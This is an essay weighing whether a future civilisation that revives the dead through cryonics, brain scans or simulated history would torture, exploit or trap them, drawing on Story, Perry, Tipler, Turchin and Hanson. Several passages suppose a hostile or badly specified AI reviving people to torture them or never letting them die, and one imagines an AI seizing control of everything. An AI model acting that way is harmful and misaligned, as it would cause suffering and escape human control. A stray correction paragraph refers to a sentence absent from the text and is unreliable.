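# Would a future civilisation torture or experiment on resurrected humans?

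## How a dead person might be brought back, and the ways it could harm them

Technological resurrection means bringing a dead person back to conscious life by technical means, in a body or in a computer. Nobody can do it today, but philosophers and futurists have proposed several ways a later civilisation might. In all of them, the revived person would depend heavily on the resurrector, which could be a society, a small group, a ruler or an AI. The resurrector would control the conditions of the new life. The question is whether a civilisation with this power would deliberately hurt the people it brought back, by torturing or experimenting on them.

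Someone dying in 2026 could sign up with Nectome, a US company that sells whole-body preservation after legal death. According to Nectome's *Less Dead* (2026), the client travels to a centre in Oregon and dies there with medical assistance. Staff begin the procedure within twelve minutes and then store the body at −32 °C, where the company expects it to remain stable for centuries. The client must decide beforehand whether staff should cremate the body or try to keep it preserved if the company is about to lose custody of it, for instance because of a major change of government. If it stays preserved, other people will decide its future. A client who chooses preservation might wake three hundred years later, when the company no longer exists, in a building run by strangers. The strangers may be kind, but if they are not, the client would have no relatives to call on and no court that would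 recognise the contract.

The philosopher Daniel Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, bases his argument on this dependence. A stored body may pass through long periods of social and technological change, and the organisation that accepted it may no longer hold it at the end. Story found only a few earlier authors who had even noted that revival might leave a person in a terrible situation they could not escape.

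### Three routes back

The oldest proposal is cryonics, in which an organisation preserves a legally dead person's body or brain at low temperature in the hope of reviving them later. The physics instructor Robert Ettinger first seriously proposed it in the 1960s, and hundreds of people are already in storage. Memory and character presumably depend on physical structures in the brain. Advocates therefore use an "information-theoretic" definition of death, under which a person is dead only when nobody could recover those structures even in principle, which can be well after the heart stops.

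A resurrector with a preserved brain could repair it using machines small enough to work inside cells, and then restart it. Story notes that scientists dispute whether the laws of nature permit such machines. Alternatively, the resurrector could scan the brain finely enough to capture its wiring and run a model of it on a computer. In *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, Alexey Turchin and Maxim Chernyakov consider simple thawing less likely than people once hoped, because freezing does so much damage.

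Scanning also requires a good theory of what neurons do, and researchers are still far from having one. Eon Systems has simulated the brain of a fruit fly. Aurelia Song, who founded Nectome and advises Eon, calls the result a "partial upload" in the discussion under Nectome's announcement. The simulation uses very simple model neurons. It also lacks the neurons of the fly's body, so software has to read roughly where the brain activity is heading and move a virtual body the same way.

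Preservation is further along than revival. Nectome reports keeping the fine structure of whole pig brains intact under realistic end-of-life conditions, using a chemical fixative that locks proteins in place, but says it has no technology for revival. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (2026), German, Akdaş and colleagues kept thin slices of mouse hippocampus, a region central to memory, in an ice-free glassy state for up to a week. After rewarming, the slices showed electrical activity and the strengthening of synapses that neuroscientists associate with learning. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (McKenzie, 2026), 334 US physicians gave a median estimate of 25.5% for the chance that preservation under ideal conditions keeps enough neural information for revival.

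People who leave no brain behind may still leave records. Turchin's *You Only Live Twice* describes collecting DNA, continuous video, autobiographical writing and psychological test results so that a later AI can build a mind to match the dead person. The AI might start with a general model of a human mind, then implant memories and adjust the model until its behaviour in tests fits the records. Or it might predict the person's next message from their past ones, much as a language model does, without modelling the brain.

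Turchin concedes that adjusting a general model would give only a rough likeness, close to a very advanced chatbot. A program that imitates a dead man's conversation but feels nothing is not a resurrected person and cannot be tortured. So this route requires abundant records and a good general model of the human mind, and it works only if running the right computation produces experience. That is a philosophical assumption, and scanned brains and simulated histories also depend on it whenever the resulting mind runs on a computer.

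The most ambitious proposal is to simulate history. Jacob Cannell's *Resurrection through simulation* (2012), an essay on the web forum LessWrong, proposes that a future superintelligence simulate part of the Earth's past while forcing the simulation to agree with all surviving evidence, chiefly scanned brains and internet archives. Cannell argues that the real people are back to the extent that the simulated ones have their thoughts and memories. Chaos might prevent this, as it prevents meteorologists from predicting the weather more than a few weeks ahead. Cannell answers that filling in a past whose outcome is partly known is easier than forecasting an unknown future.

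Turchin turns the idea into a procedure. The AI gathers all available data, including DNA from graves and soil, then starts the simulation from known conditions and steers it towards known results, such as Homer writing the *Iliad*. Whenever a simulated person dies, the AI records the state of that person's mind. When the simulation of history ends, it moves the recorded minds into a second simulation, an afterlife that may at first resemble what each person's religion led them to expect, and gradually teaches them where they really are. Simulating everyone takes fewer resources per person than simulating one person, because simulating a single life properly means simulating the hundreds or thousands of people who took part in it. Each piece of evidence also helps reconstruct more people, since proof that a medieval town had a tower fixes a small part of the memory of everyone who lived there.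 The whole project might take the resources of a solar system, by Turchin's estimate, and its accuracy would fall steeply for the remote past.

Much of the past has left no trace, so reconstruction and simulation both have to fill gaps. Turchin gives the example of Bob, who wants his dead friend John back but remembers only that his surname was Smith or Simpson. If Bob tosses a coin and it comes up Simpson, he gets a plausible friend, but the John Smith he knew stays dead. Turchin proposes tossing a quantum coin instead, supposing that reality contains many branches. A Bob who lost a Smith may then create a Simpson, while a Bob in another branch who lost a Simpson creates a Smith, so each dead man gets a living counterpart in some branch. The outcomes have to balance in what Turchin calls measure, roughly the share of all copies of a person that falls under a given outcome. The scheme works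 only if such branches exist and the Bobs in them also use quantum coins, and even then Bob may get a stranger.

These proposals differ in whom they could bring back. Cryonics could bring back people who arranged for it, or whose families did, and anyone can avoid it by choosing cremation. Reconstruction could bring back anyone who left enough records, and a simulated history could bring back nearly everyone who has ever lived, with or without their agreement. Turchin suggests leaving out people who said while alive that they did not want to be simulated, but that protects them only if the resurrector respects their wish.

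All of this remains hypothetical. Turchin and Chernyakov, who are sympathetic to the idea of resurrecting the dead, write that "no method is currently possible". One of their conditions for success is that later generations take an interest in resurrection and settle the ethical and legal questions in favour of it. That interest need not be kind, since researchers or a tyrant might also have reasons to bring back the dead.

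### Whether the one who wakes is the one who died

How much this should worry someone alive now depends on whether the person who wakes up would be them. Cannell and Turchin both accept the pattern view of identity, on which a person survives wherever their psychological pattern continues, even in a copy. For Turchin, a copy and the original count as the same person if a mind could not tell from its own experience which of the two it was, even if it could compare them. Cannell adds that the match can come in degrees, so an imperfect reconstruction is a partial success.

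Many people think instead that even an exact copy of them would be someone else. Turchin and Chernyakov separate the question of whether an exact copy would be me from the question of how similar our minds are, which is a matter of information and can in principle be measured. Anyone who thinks the copy would not be me must think that identity requires something more, such as a soul or an unbroken stream of consciousness. They object that nobody can measure either of those. The same objection seems to apply to the pattern view, since no experiment could confirm it. A copy with all of a dead woman's memories would sincerely report being her whichever view were true.

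(Correction to the paragraph above: the sentence beginning "This seems to me-too" should read "The same goes for the pattern view, since no experiment could confirm it either.")

One participant in the discussion under Cannell's essay took a position in between. A person can accept that they would survive as a scan of their brain, because the scan comes directly from the brain, but deny that they would survive if an entirely new process happened to produce the same pattern. Someone replied that identical computer files contain no trace of how they were made, so nothing could distinguish the two minds, and that a simulation retracing real history would not match the dead by coincidence anyway.

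The risk to the original person therefore depends on the route. If a resurrector repairs and restarts the original brain, even many people who distrust copies would agree that the original patient has woken up. A scan counts as the same person under both the pattern view and the position in between. A mind built from records clearly counts as the same person only under the pattern view.

If a copy is always a different person, the dead risk nothing from scanning, reconstruction or simulation. A woman who died in 1950 would feel none of the pain that a future laboratory inflicted on her double, and while she lived she had no selfish reason to fear it. But the double would feel it. The double would also remember her childhood and believe it was her, and being mistaken about that would not make the pain any milder. Torturing the double would be wrong whether the victim is the woman herself,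 as the pattern view holds, or a new person with her memories. The dispute over identity does determine whether people alive now have a personal stake in how resurrectors behave.

### Four kinds of harm

Debates about resurrection often run together bad outcomes that have little in common. Story's examples alone cover four kinds.

A resurrector's goal might be to cause suffering, out of cruelty, hatred or a belief that the dead deserve it. Story imagines that our world is a simulation whose makers intend to punish cryonics users with billions of years of agony, but sets the case aside because no evidence supports it. Turchin gives more attention to a related fear, that a hostile AI might resurrect people to torture them.

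A resurrector might also cause suffering as a means to something else, with no interest in the pain itself. Story describes future humans or a superintelligent AI who keep a revived person alive and carry out agonising research on them without compunction. Story considers this perhaps unlikely but a real possibility, since intelligent beings sometimes harm others when it is expedient and a revived person would offer a rare chance to learn about the past. Someone might also force revived people to work, or hurt them or threaten to hurt them to put pressure on somebody else.

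Resurrection could also cause suffering that nobody intended. A revival might fail and leave the patient in pain and confusion for a few minutes before a final death, which Story treats as about equivalent to never waking. Reconstruction could fail on a larger scale. Turchin points out that any real person has far more slightly wrong versions than exact ones, so generating minds at random would mostly produce garbage or damaged minds and would probably cause suffering. A faithful simulation of history would also make its inhabitants relive the pain of their first lives.

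Finally, a revived person might be caught in what Story calls a trap situation, a life that has permanently ceased to be worth living and that the person cannot end. In Story's example, a company uploads a person to a virtual world that runs at 10,000 times normal speed. The person finds life there unbearably tedious and wants to end it, but the company forbids its profitable residents to kill themselves. Fifty years pass outside while the resident lives through 500,000. A trap could also arise without greed. A government might prohibit suicide in virtual worlds for generally sound protective reasons, and the rule might still imprison a revived person whose needs differed from everyone else's.

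The four can occur together, and confinement makes each of the others worse because the suffering can continue for as long as the victim is kept from dying. But they have different causes, so preventing them would take different measures. Better engineering would reduce the number of botched revivals but would not stop a sadist. Good intentions would rule out cruelty and most exploitation, but a well-meaning resurrector could still damage a mind by accident or lock someone into a life they hated. Torture and experimentation fall under the two deliberate kinds of harm, suffering wanted for itself and suffering used as a means, which are the main concern when people ask whether a future civilisation would mistreat the dead. Whether either is likely depends on what resurrectors would want and whether hurting a resurrected person would help them get it.

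## The case that a civilisation able to resurrect people would treat them well

Many people who hope for revival expect kindness from whoever revives them. This expectation rests on the moral maturation thesis, which holds that a civilisation advanced enough to resurrect people would probably be too morally advanced to mistreat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has signed up for cryonics, gives a hopeful version of it in his essay *You Only Live Twice* (not Turchin's work of the same title). People once accepted slavery and the deaths of infants as part of how the world worked, but later generations did not. We now think medieval peasants deserved more dignity than they would have thought to ask for. Yudkowsky suggests that future people may likewise value our lives more than we dare to.

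However, a past trend can stop or reverse. A stronger case needs a reason why a civilisation able to resurrect people would also tend to want to treat them well.

### Perry on enlightened self-interest

The cryonics advocate R. Michael Perry tries to make this case in "Will the Good Prevail?", chapter 11 of *Forever for All* (2000). Perry believes that reality contains every possible finite history, so that anyone who dies will wake up again somewhere. He accepts the pattern view of identity, and uses "continuer" to mean a later person who carries on a dead person's memories and character. If every possible history happens, some continuers must wake up in the hands of a torturer. Perry therefore argues only that cruel resurrections are a tiny share of the total.

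Perry imagines a survey to explain what such a share would mean. A large group of people fall asleep in similar bedrooms, and a few die in the night in a freak explosion. Surveyors then search all of reality for anyone who remembers going to bed in one of those rooms, and note whether each first woke to light or darkness. They could also limit the survey to the people who died, and ask whether waking was pleasant or frightening. Perry admits that the percentages might never settle as the survey grew.

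A continuer could arise by chance or be made deliberately. Chance might assemble one on an airless planet, but Perry thinks an avalanche is more likely to build a house. It is less far-fetched that someone might be born who happened to develop a dead person's memories, but nearly every birth would produce somebody else, and Perry expects such accidents only in the limited period before a species takes control of its own biology. An intelligent being trying to make a continuer would succeed far more often. So nearly all of the dead who wake up will do so because somebody with very advanced technology decided to bring them back. Perry expects such beings to live for an extremely long time, as he expects humans to do if things go reasonably well.

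Perry argues that even a purely selfish immortal would do best to follow something like the Golden Rule. A being that lives long enough will probably face retaliation for its cruelty, while kindness tends to bring favours in return. Indifference avoids the retaliation but misses out on the favours. Perry draws on Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*, which shows that under the right conditions the best selfish strategy is to be friendly to anyone who has not been unfriendly first. This strategy works better when being friendly takes little sacrifice, which Perry expects to be the case with advanced technology.

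The arguments so far don't include a reason to resurrect a human. Perry considers several motives and quickly dismisses the worrying ones. He thinks sadism is unlikely because cruelty is bad policy. He also thinks an advanced being would have little interest in keeping a revived human as a pet or in watching primitive creatures multiply, suffer and die, and he asks whether we would want to breed a vast colony of rats. He suggests that the being would find it more rewarding to see what the human could become, and eventually to have another advanced being to talk to. It would still be interested in the person's primitive beginnings, as people today are interested in the Wright brothers' first aeroplane because aviation has come so far since.

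Perry also answers the worry that the revived person could never catch up with their resurrector. As time passes, the difference in age matters less. If the resurrector is a million years old at the revival, the revived person will be half its age after a million years and 90% of its age after nine million. Long before then, Perry thinks, the younger mind would have ideas that interested the older one, because no single mind could explore everything there is to discover.

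Perry accepts that a good being might turn bad and torture someone for eons, but he compares the chance to that of air freezing solid in a bonfire, and he expects others to step in before it went far. He also thinks that advanced people will redesign themselves so that they cannot feel intolerable pain. He thinks no one could deserve eternal punishment, since all wrongdoing has causes outside the wrongdoer.

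He says very little about experiments. In the previous chapter he mentions scientists conducting experiments among those who might recreate the dead, but he never asks whether the experiments would hurt. His comparison with rats is awkward for him, because laboratories breed enormous numbers of rats for their usefulness, and the people who experiment on them are mostly not sadists. An advanced being with no wish to watch humans suffer might still keep a colony of them for research.

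The larger difficulty is that a revived person cannot retaliate. Perry replies that stronger, benevolent beings would oppose anyone who was cruel to the weak. But this assumes that the strongest beings are benevolent and willing to act for strangers, which is a large part of what he set out to show. The prospect that the revived person will eventually become the resurrector's equal does not solve the problem either, because a resurrector who feared this could stop its victim from developing.

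Twenty years later, Perry's *Some Thoughts on "Coming Back"* (2020) described the sort of revival he has in mind. Kirsten, an elderly cryonicist who died of cancer, wakes up healthy in a virtual hospital room on a platform orbiting the sun. Her revivers learned to emulate human brains under careful supervision meant to protect civil rights and minimise suffering. They give her a copy of her home town, where her dog is waiting for her. Her guide is James Bedford, who was frozen in 1967 and now counsels other revived people. He assures Kirsten that she will not owe a trillion-dollar debt, though her hosts hope that the people they help will help them in turn. The story is an attractive picture of the reciprocity Perry predicts, but Kirsten remains entirely dependent on her hosts, since a consortium called the Sysop controls the world she lives in.

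### Tipler on benevolence at the end of time

In *The Physics of Immortality*, the physicist Frank Tipler (1994) makes a similar argument on a much larger scale. He expects life to spread throughout the universe before the universe eventually collapses. As the collapse neared its end, the computing power available to life would grow without limit, allowing life to emulate everyone who has ever lived. Tipler calls the final state the Omega Point and identifies it with God. He acknowledges that the dead could neither pay for their new lives nor force anyone to continue them, so their treatment would be "entirely up to the Omega Point".

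Tipler nevertheless expects kindness. He argues that survival near the end of the universe will require more and more cooperation, which usually goes with altruism. If the resurrection happens late enough, looking after all of humanity forever will also take only a tiny fraction of the computing power then available. Since treating people well would take hardly more computing power than treating them badly, he thinks we can reasonably count on good treatment.

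Tipler then tries to make this more precise with game theory. He cites research by Axelrod and others showing that friendliness is advantageous when two parties care enough about the future and are nearly certain to meet again. Tipler thinks both conditions will hold. The beings of the far future will expect to live forever, and in the collapsing universe he describes, every region will remain within reach of every other, so everyone can expect to deal with everyone else infinitely often. He therefore expects them to adopt a general policy of helping others when it requires little sacrifice, and he thinks this would cover the resurrected too.

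This reasoning is weaker when one party has no way to refuse to cooperate. Suppose two players each gain 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 point if neither does, while a player who exploits a cooperative partner gains 5 and the partner gets nothing. Over ten rounds, steady cooperation earns each player 30 points. A player who exploits the other in the first round, and whose partner then refuses to cooperate again, earns 5 points and then 1 point in each of the nine remaining rounds, for a total of 14. So cooperating is the better strategy. But if the partner is a mind running on the first player's computer and cannot refuse, the first player can take 5 points every round and finish with 50, and the advantage of exploitation grows with each added round.

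Cooperation among powerful beings therefore does not guarantee that they would treat the powerless kindly. It might encourage kindness indirectly. A being's equals might distrust it and refuse to deal with it if they knew it tortured its prisoners. Or those in the habit of being kind to some people might find it hard to be cruel to others. Both are plausible, but neither follows from the game theory, and human societies have often combined trust among citizens with brutality towards slaves.

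Tipler also uses the economist Gary Becker's definition of altruism, in which one person is altruistic towards another if they treat the other's welfare as an end in itself and become happier when the other does. Becker points out that this also describes love, and Tipler concludes that if we receive immortality, it will be because the Omega Point loves us. But the definition describes what love would involve without giving any reason to expect the Omega Point to feel it, and Tipler calls his argument that we will receive immortality "nonrigorous".

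Two details in Tipler's account should also worry an optimist. First, the selfish motive he gives for resurrecting humans is historical research, which the beings of the far future would pursue because they need total knowledge to survive. He introduces kindness afterwards, as a reason to keep the subjects alive once the research has brought them back. Second, he says that the same reasons for resurrection apply to cockroaches and flies, but that the resurrectors would have no motive to give them eternal life. He thinks humans qualify because they could in principle solve any solvable problem, given enough time and memory, while most animals could not. Beings far more capable than us might set a different standard, and Tipler acknowledges that they would make the decision.

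Tipler's physics requires the universe to collapse, but astronomers now have good evidence that its expansion is speeding up, which makes a collapse unlikely. Without one, distant civilisations may lose all contact, and his claim that everyone will meet everyone else infinitely often fails. His point about resources does not depend on a collapse, since any civilisation with vast computing power could house the dead comfortably using a small part of it.

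### Whether cruel civilisations would survive long enough

Some writers on extraterrestrial life have argued that aggressive civilisations tend to destroy themselves. Carl Sagan, in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), describes planets whose inhabitants discover science and soon gain the power to save or take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive, while others perish. A contributor to Cato Unbound summarises Sagan as claiming that species which failed to cure themselves of aggression would wipe themselves out, and adds that he had political and moral motives for saying so and that the claim also helped to explain why astronomers have heard from nobody.

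*Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) gives a more careful version of the argument. Refusing to cooperate is risky, so uncooperative civilisations may tend to die out sooner, and one that has lasted long enough to explore the galaxy may have had to outgrow its aggression. The paper also argues that if rapid growth is unsustainable even for a civilisation with a galaxy to expand into, the long-lived ones will mostly be those that learned to use resources sustainably, and they would have little need to take anything from us.

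The argument carries over fairly naturally to resurrection. Repairing a brain one cell at a time, or simulating the whole of history, would take extraordinary control over matter and energy. A civilisation with that control could also build terrible weapons. If it still exists, it has presumably found some way to avoid using them on itself.

But a civilisation can avoid destroying itself without becoming kind. A stable tyranny might survive, and so might a society whose members live in peace with one another but care nothing for anyone else. Aggressive civilisations destroy themselves through conflict between parties who can destroy each other. Revived people could not destroy anyone, so mistreating them would not carry that risk. Self-destruction also takes time, so if resurrection technology arrives soon after the dangerous weapons, some aggressive civilisations will be able to use it before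 they collapse.

Perry himself gives a reason to doubt that the process is reliable. In discussing why we see no aliens, he argues that a civilisation spread through a large volume of space would be hard to wipe out, because some of its members would survive almost any catastrophe. He means this as good news for humanity, but if he is right, an aggressive civilisation could also protect itself by spreading out.

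Baum and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that surviving civilisations would be kind. A civilisation might evolve in less desirable ways, and it need not be united. Humans disagree about nearly everything, and aliens may too, so their conduct could change abruptly if a different faction took power. Impartial ethics might not protect us either. A civilisation that gave equal weight to everyone's interests might still harm humanity because it thought it could put our resources to better use, or because it valued Earth's ecosystems and saw us destroying them. By the same reasoning, an impartial resurrector might hurt a few revived people if it expected the results to benefit many more.

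### Who would take the trouble

According to the selection argument, civilisations that resurrect people should be kinder than average, even if many advanced civilisations are not kind. Resurrection takes effort, and people who care about the dead have the strongest reason to make that effort, so most civilisations that are not kind may never resurrect anybody. Some cryonicists hope for an especially favourable case, in which their own organisation revives them and its staff include friends and relatives.

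Invented numbers make it easier to see how much this argument can prove. Suppose that 60% of the civilisations able to resurrect people are caring, 38% are indifferent and 2% are cruel, and that half of the caring ones, 1% of the indifferent ones and 20% of the cruel ones resurrect people. Then 30% of all these civilisations are caring resurrectors, 0.38% are indifferent resurrectors and 0.4% are cruel resurrectors, for a total of 30.78%. About 1.3% of the civilisations that resurrect people (0.4 / 30.78), or roughly one in 77, are therefore cruel.

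Now suppose that only 10% of the civilisations are caring, 88% are indifferent and 2% are cruel, and that 5% of the indifferent ones resurrect people because they have found a use for the dead in research. Just over half of the civilisations that resurrect people are then caring, about 45% are indifferent and 4% are cruel. The table shows the effect of changing each assumption separately. In every row, half of the caring civilisations and a fifth of the cruel ones resurrect people.

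| Caring / indifferent / cruel civilisations | Indifferent ones that resurrect | Caring share of resurrectors | Indifferent share | Cruel share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 38% / 2% | 1% | 97.5% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 60% / 38% / 2% | 5% | 92.9% | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 10% / 88% / 2% | 1% | 79.6% | 14.0% | 6.4% |
| 10% / 88% / 2% | 5% | 51.0% | 44.9% | 4.1% |

The selection effect is real, since even in the last row, where only a tenth of civilisations are caring, they make up half of the resurrectors. But the very reassuring result in the first row depends mainly on assuming that caring civilisations are common, which is close to assuming the moral maturation thesis. An interest in research makes little difference when most civilisations are caring, but a large difference when most are indifferent.

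Selection can even raise the proportion of cruel civilisations. They are 2% of all civilisations in every row, but 6.4% of those that resurrect people in the third row. Their share of resurrectors exceeds 2% whenever they are more likely than the average civilisation to resurrect people. About 6% of all civilisations do so in the third row and about 31% in the first, compared with 20% of cruel ones, so the cruel share rises in the third row and falls in the first. The argument therefore depends on how much use cruel civilisations would have for the dead. If they had almost none, and only 1% of them resurrected anyone, their share of resurrectors in the first row would fall below one in a thousand.

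Counting civilisations may also be misleading, because a person who might wake up has more reason to care about how many awakenings go badly. Suppose each cruel civilisation in the first row makes a hundred copies of a dead person and every other civilisation makes one. Cruel civilisations would then account for about 57% of that person's awakenings, despite being only 1.3% of the resurrecting civilisations. However, the share of indifferent civilisations doesn't measure suffering, because a civilisation that revived people only to study them might interview them politely and let them go.

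A small group whose motives differ from the rest of their civilisation's might also carry out resurrections. Perry argues that an alien population would contain many opinions, so some aliens would probably want to greet us even if most did not, though he allows that advanced beings might become more uniform. If they stayed varied, a mostly kind civilisation could still contain a few people who wanted to revive the dead for bad reasons, and it would have to detect and stop them.

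How likely good treatment is depends partly on cost. Perry and Tipler expect kindness partly because advanced technology would make it inexpensive, but the selection argument works best when resurrection is expensive, since only people with a strong motive will then pay for it. If anybody could rebuild a dead person in an afternoon, bored hobbyists and sadists might do it. Both arguments could hold if resurrection were difficult enough to discourage casual use but looking after the revived were easy. Cryonics might meet those conditions for a time, because someone has to keep the bodies cold for many years and then repair them. A mind built from public records would not need that long care, and copying it afterwards would be even easier.

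### When good intentions are not enough

In *Cryonics for all?*, Tena Thau (2020) argues from a principle of beneficence that governments should promote cryonics, and considers whether they should fund, encourage or even require it. Thau thinks that objections based on cost and population do not defeat the case for this, and that autonomy supports such policies. Thau regards the possibility that revivers might make the preserved suffer as the most serious objection. A government that required preservation would expose people to that risk whether or not they were willing to take it.

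In reply to the moral maturation thesis, Story grants that a technologically advanced society might well be morally advanced too, but argues that nobody can know this for certain. On its own, this is a modest reply, since nobody knows anything about the distant future for certain, but it is enough to refute the claim that a person who chooses cryonics has nothing to lose, which is Story's aim. It does not show that the danger is large. Someone who thought the chance of cruelty was one in a million could accept everything Story says and still sign up.

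In an earlier essay, Story gives no probability of waking up in a trap situation because he sees no clear way to estimate it from the present, though he thinks it is definitely above zero. People who run cryonics organisations today will say they would never revive anyone into such a situation. Story gives these assurances little weight because the people making them will probably be dead before revival becomes possible.

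His other reply, that kind people can also trap someone, is harder to answer because it applies even if the thesis is true. Besides the ban on suicide in virtual worlds, he describes a similar ban that traps a person who cannot adjust to a radically unfamiliar society. In another case, preservation damages the brain beyond repair, and advanced technology keeps the patient alive for centuries with severe dementia.

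The optimists' own accounts leave room for this kind of trouble. Perry warns that advanced beings may be benevolent in ways we would not recognise until we were more enlightened ourselves, and he thinks quite a lot of hardship might be good for us. Tipler's Omega Point would not let revived people keep harming others. It might hold the flawed ones in a purgatory and guide them towards perfection, and if someone resisted forever, the process would never end. Tipler is willing to call that outcome hell, but he sees it as a sign of infinite love because the Omega Point would be refusing to give up on anyone. He adds that the people in it would enjoy every pleasure consistent with their correction. This might be little comfort to someone who wanted to be left alone or to die.

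Well-meant mistakes could matter more than cruelty if most resurrectors are kind. In the first row of the table, if one in twenty of the caring civilisations that resurrect people left them in a trap situation, those civilisations would outnumber the cruel resurrectors by nearly four to one. A right to die would prevent many such traps, but a humane society might hesitate to grant it to someone who had just woken up, confused and grieving, in an unfamiliar century.

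## The case that a cruel or selfish civilisation would have no use for the dead

The substitution argument holds that anyone wanting minds to exploit or hurt could make new ones more easily than they could revive the dead. If so, slave owners and torturers would leave the dead alone, and nearly everyone who resurrected people would have a kinder reason for doing it. A person hoping for revival might then not have to trust in anyone's goodness.

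Synaptic, a pseudonymous contributor to LessWrong, made this case in a June 2017 post arguing that outcomes worse than death are a poor reason for most people to avoid cryonics. Synaptic argues that a society that wanted slaves and could revive cryonics patients could almost certainly also create more people at low cost, so it would gain nothing by filling its workforce through a complicated technique that might not work. Synaptic adds that a society or an AI that wanted to torture humans could simulate people who suited its purposes more precisely than the people in storage.

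Synaptic adds that a hostile AI would probably simulate every possible mind, and so would torture a given person whether or not anyone had preserved their brain. This point is much weaker than the rest. If a thousand yes-or-no facts were enough to tell any possible mind from any other, there would be 2^1000 possible minds, or about 10^301, while the observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms. No AI could simulate them all, so it would have to choose, and a preserved brain might make its owner easier to choose. Synaptic also agreed in the comments that signing up for cryonics makes an outcome worse than death more likely, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that preservation would make no difference.

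A commenter called lmm had made a similar argument three years earlier, under topynate's essay *Recreational Cryonics* (2014). lmm thought that an AI looking for company or amusement would find copies of itself far more engaging than humans, and that it could create minds from nothing more easily than it could repair a frozen brain.

This argument assumes that new people are cheap to make, which is true if a civilisation can design an adult mind on a computer but not if it has to raise children. In *The Future of Slavery*, a 2016 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson says that slave owners through most of history captured adults in war and seldom raised slaves from birth, probably because interest rates were too high. Feeding and housing a child for $10,000 a year costs $180,000 over eighteen years, but at 10% interest the total cost is about $456,000 by the time the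 child can do a full day's work. Owners in the American South did raise slaves from birth, at a time when interest rates were unusually low and importing slaves was illegal. The economist Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some of the post's historical claims were wrong or disputable. If the general pattern holds, though, slave owners have taken people from whichever source was cheaper, and a preserved adult who already has a language and an education might sometimes be cheaper than a baby.

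### Powers that would not care

A simpler argument is that a future power indifferent to humans would have no reason to revive any. topynate argues that the vast majority of possible AIs with goals incompatible with human life would not be concerned with humans at all. They would see human bodies as matter to put to other uses, and simulated humans as a waste of computing power. In *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?*, an earlier discussion started by Synaptic, one participant expected indifferent minds to ignore the preserved brains until they wanted the space, then destroy them without reviving anybody. Neglect would have the same result, because cryonics patients stay cold only while somebody keeps topping up the liquid nitrogen.

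This argument is persuasive for a power with no interest in humans, but a commenter called jmmcd pointed out that people build AIs for human purposes rather than picking goals at random from all possible goals, so even a badly made AI might have goals that refer to humans. A participant in the earlier discussion worried most about an AI whose makers had partly succeeded in making it friendly, so that it took account of people in the wrong way. For example, an AI with the single goal of keeping people alive might revive everyone in storage and never let any of them die.

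Topynate also came to doubt the argument. Even a very rational AI cannot know in advance which lines of thought will pay off, so it might spend a small part of its resources on something like play, and that could be enough. Suppose the AI decided to run every thought experiment humans had ever recorded, including some that involve terrible suffering. Topynate allows for ten billion people with a thousand ideas each, at 10^30 computing operations per idea, or 10^43 in total. A computer weighing 10,000 tonnes and working far below its physical limits could do this in one second.

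Another commenter replied that humans play because of flaws in how our minds work, and that topynate had given no mechanism that would make an AI act out such scenarios. The substitution argument is another reply, since most thought experiments need a human, but not a particular one. Still, topynate's arithmetic shows why indifference is not very reliable protection when running a mind takes almost no resources, since the AI would need only a slight reason to do it.

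A company that is indifferent to the dead will leave them alone while they are useless and exploit them if they become profitable. Their safety therefore depends on what they are worth and what it costs to get them.

### What changes once someone has scanned the brain

The first revival would be extremely expensive by present standards. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to check the traced connections. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost per neuron falling from about $16,000 in 1986 towards about $1 by 2030. But a human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so even at $1 each a complete map would cost $86 billion, and turning the map into a working mind would take further work.

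However, the resurrector pays for the scan only once and can then copy the mind as a file. A slave owner can copy a newly created mind just as easily, so copying doesn't remove the cost advantage of creating new people.

The two effects are easier to separate with invented figures. Suppose each attempt to scan and repair a preserved brain costs $20 million and half the attempts fail, so each success costs $40 million on average. Training the revived person for a modern job costs another $100,000. Creating and training a new adult mind costs $1 million, and copying any finished mind costs $1.

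| Situation | Cost per worker, reviving | Cost per worker, creating |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, no scan yet | $40.1 million | $1 million |
| A million copies, no scan yet | $41.10 | $2.00 |
| One worker, repaired scan on file | about $100,000 | $1 million |
| A million copies, repaired scan on file | $1.10 | $2.00 |

Creating a new mind is cheaper than reviving a dead one in the first two rows, as Synaptic expects. With mass copying, creating is still cheaper, but the difference hardly matters. If running each worker costs $1,000, the totals in the second row become $1,041.10 for a revived mind and $1,002 for a new one, so a revived mind that produced 4% more would be worth the extra money.

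Reviving is cheaper when a successful scan plus retraining costs less than a new mind. With these figures, that happens when a successful scan costs less than $900,000. It also happens when somebody else has already paid, as in the last two rows.

A cruel or selfish group might not have to pay for the scanning itself. A kind organisation could scan its patients at great expense so that they could live again, and a thief or a corrupt successor could then take the files. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, warns that pirates who got hold of one copy of a person could make millions more and force them to work under torture. The selection argument gives little reassurance here, because the people who care enough to scan the dead may not be the ones who end up with the scans.

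The scans might be public. A participant in the discussion that Synaptic started imagined that anyone could download them. Children would run the dead while learning to use the software, programmers would test poker bots on them, and a search company would make them read every page on the internet to help rank the results. These users would have no special interest in the dead, and would use the scans because they were free and worked. Biologists all over the world have used cells taken from Henrietta Lacks in 1951 for much the same reason.

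Topynate, who had raised a similar possibility after reading a story by Greg Egan, later argued that such a world could not last. If ordinary people had enough computing power to run minds at will, one of them would eventually use it to produce an AI that took control of everything, and then only that AI's wishes would matter. But a mind running at a thousand times normal speed could experience a long time before that happened.

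### Whether anyone would want the dead as workers

Being cheap to copy endangers a resurrected person only if someone has a use for the copies. Hanson has given the most detailed description of a possible economy of copied minds. He supposes that people learn to scan a brain and run a model of it before they learn to write software as capable as a human. He calls these models ems, short for emulations. An em needs no upbringing, so an employer can fill any number of jobs by copying someone who already does the work well.

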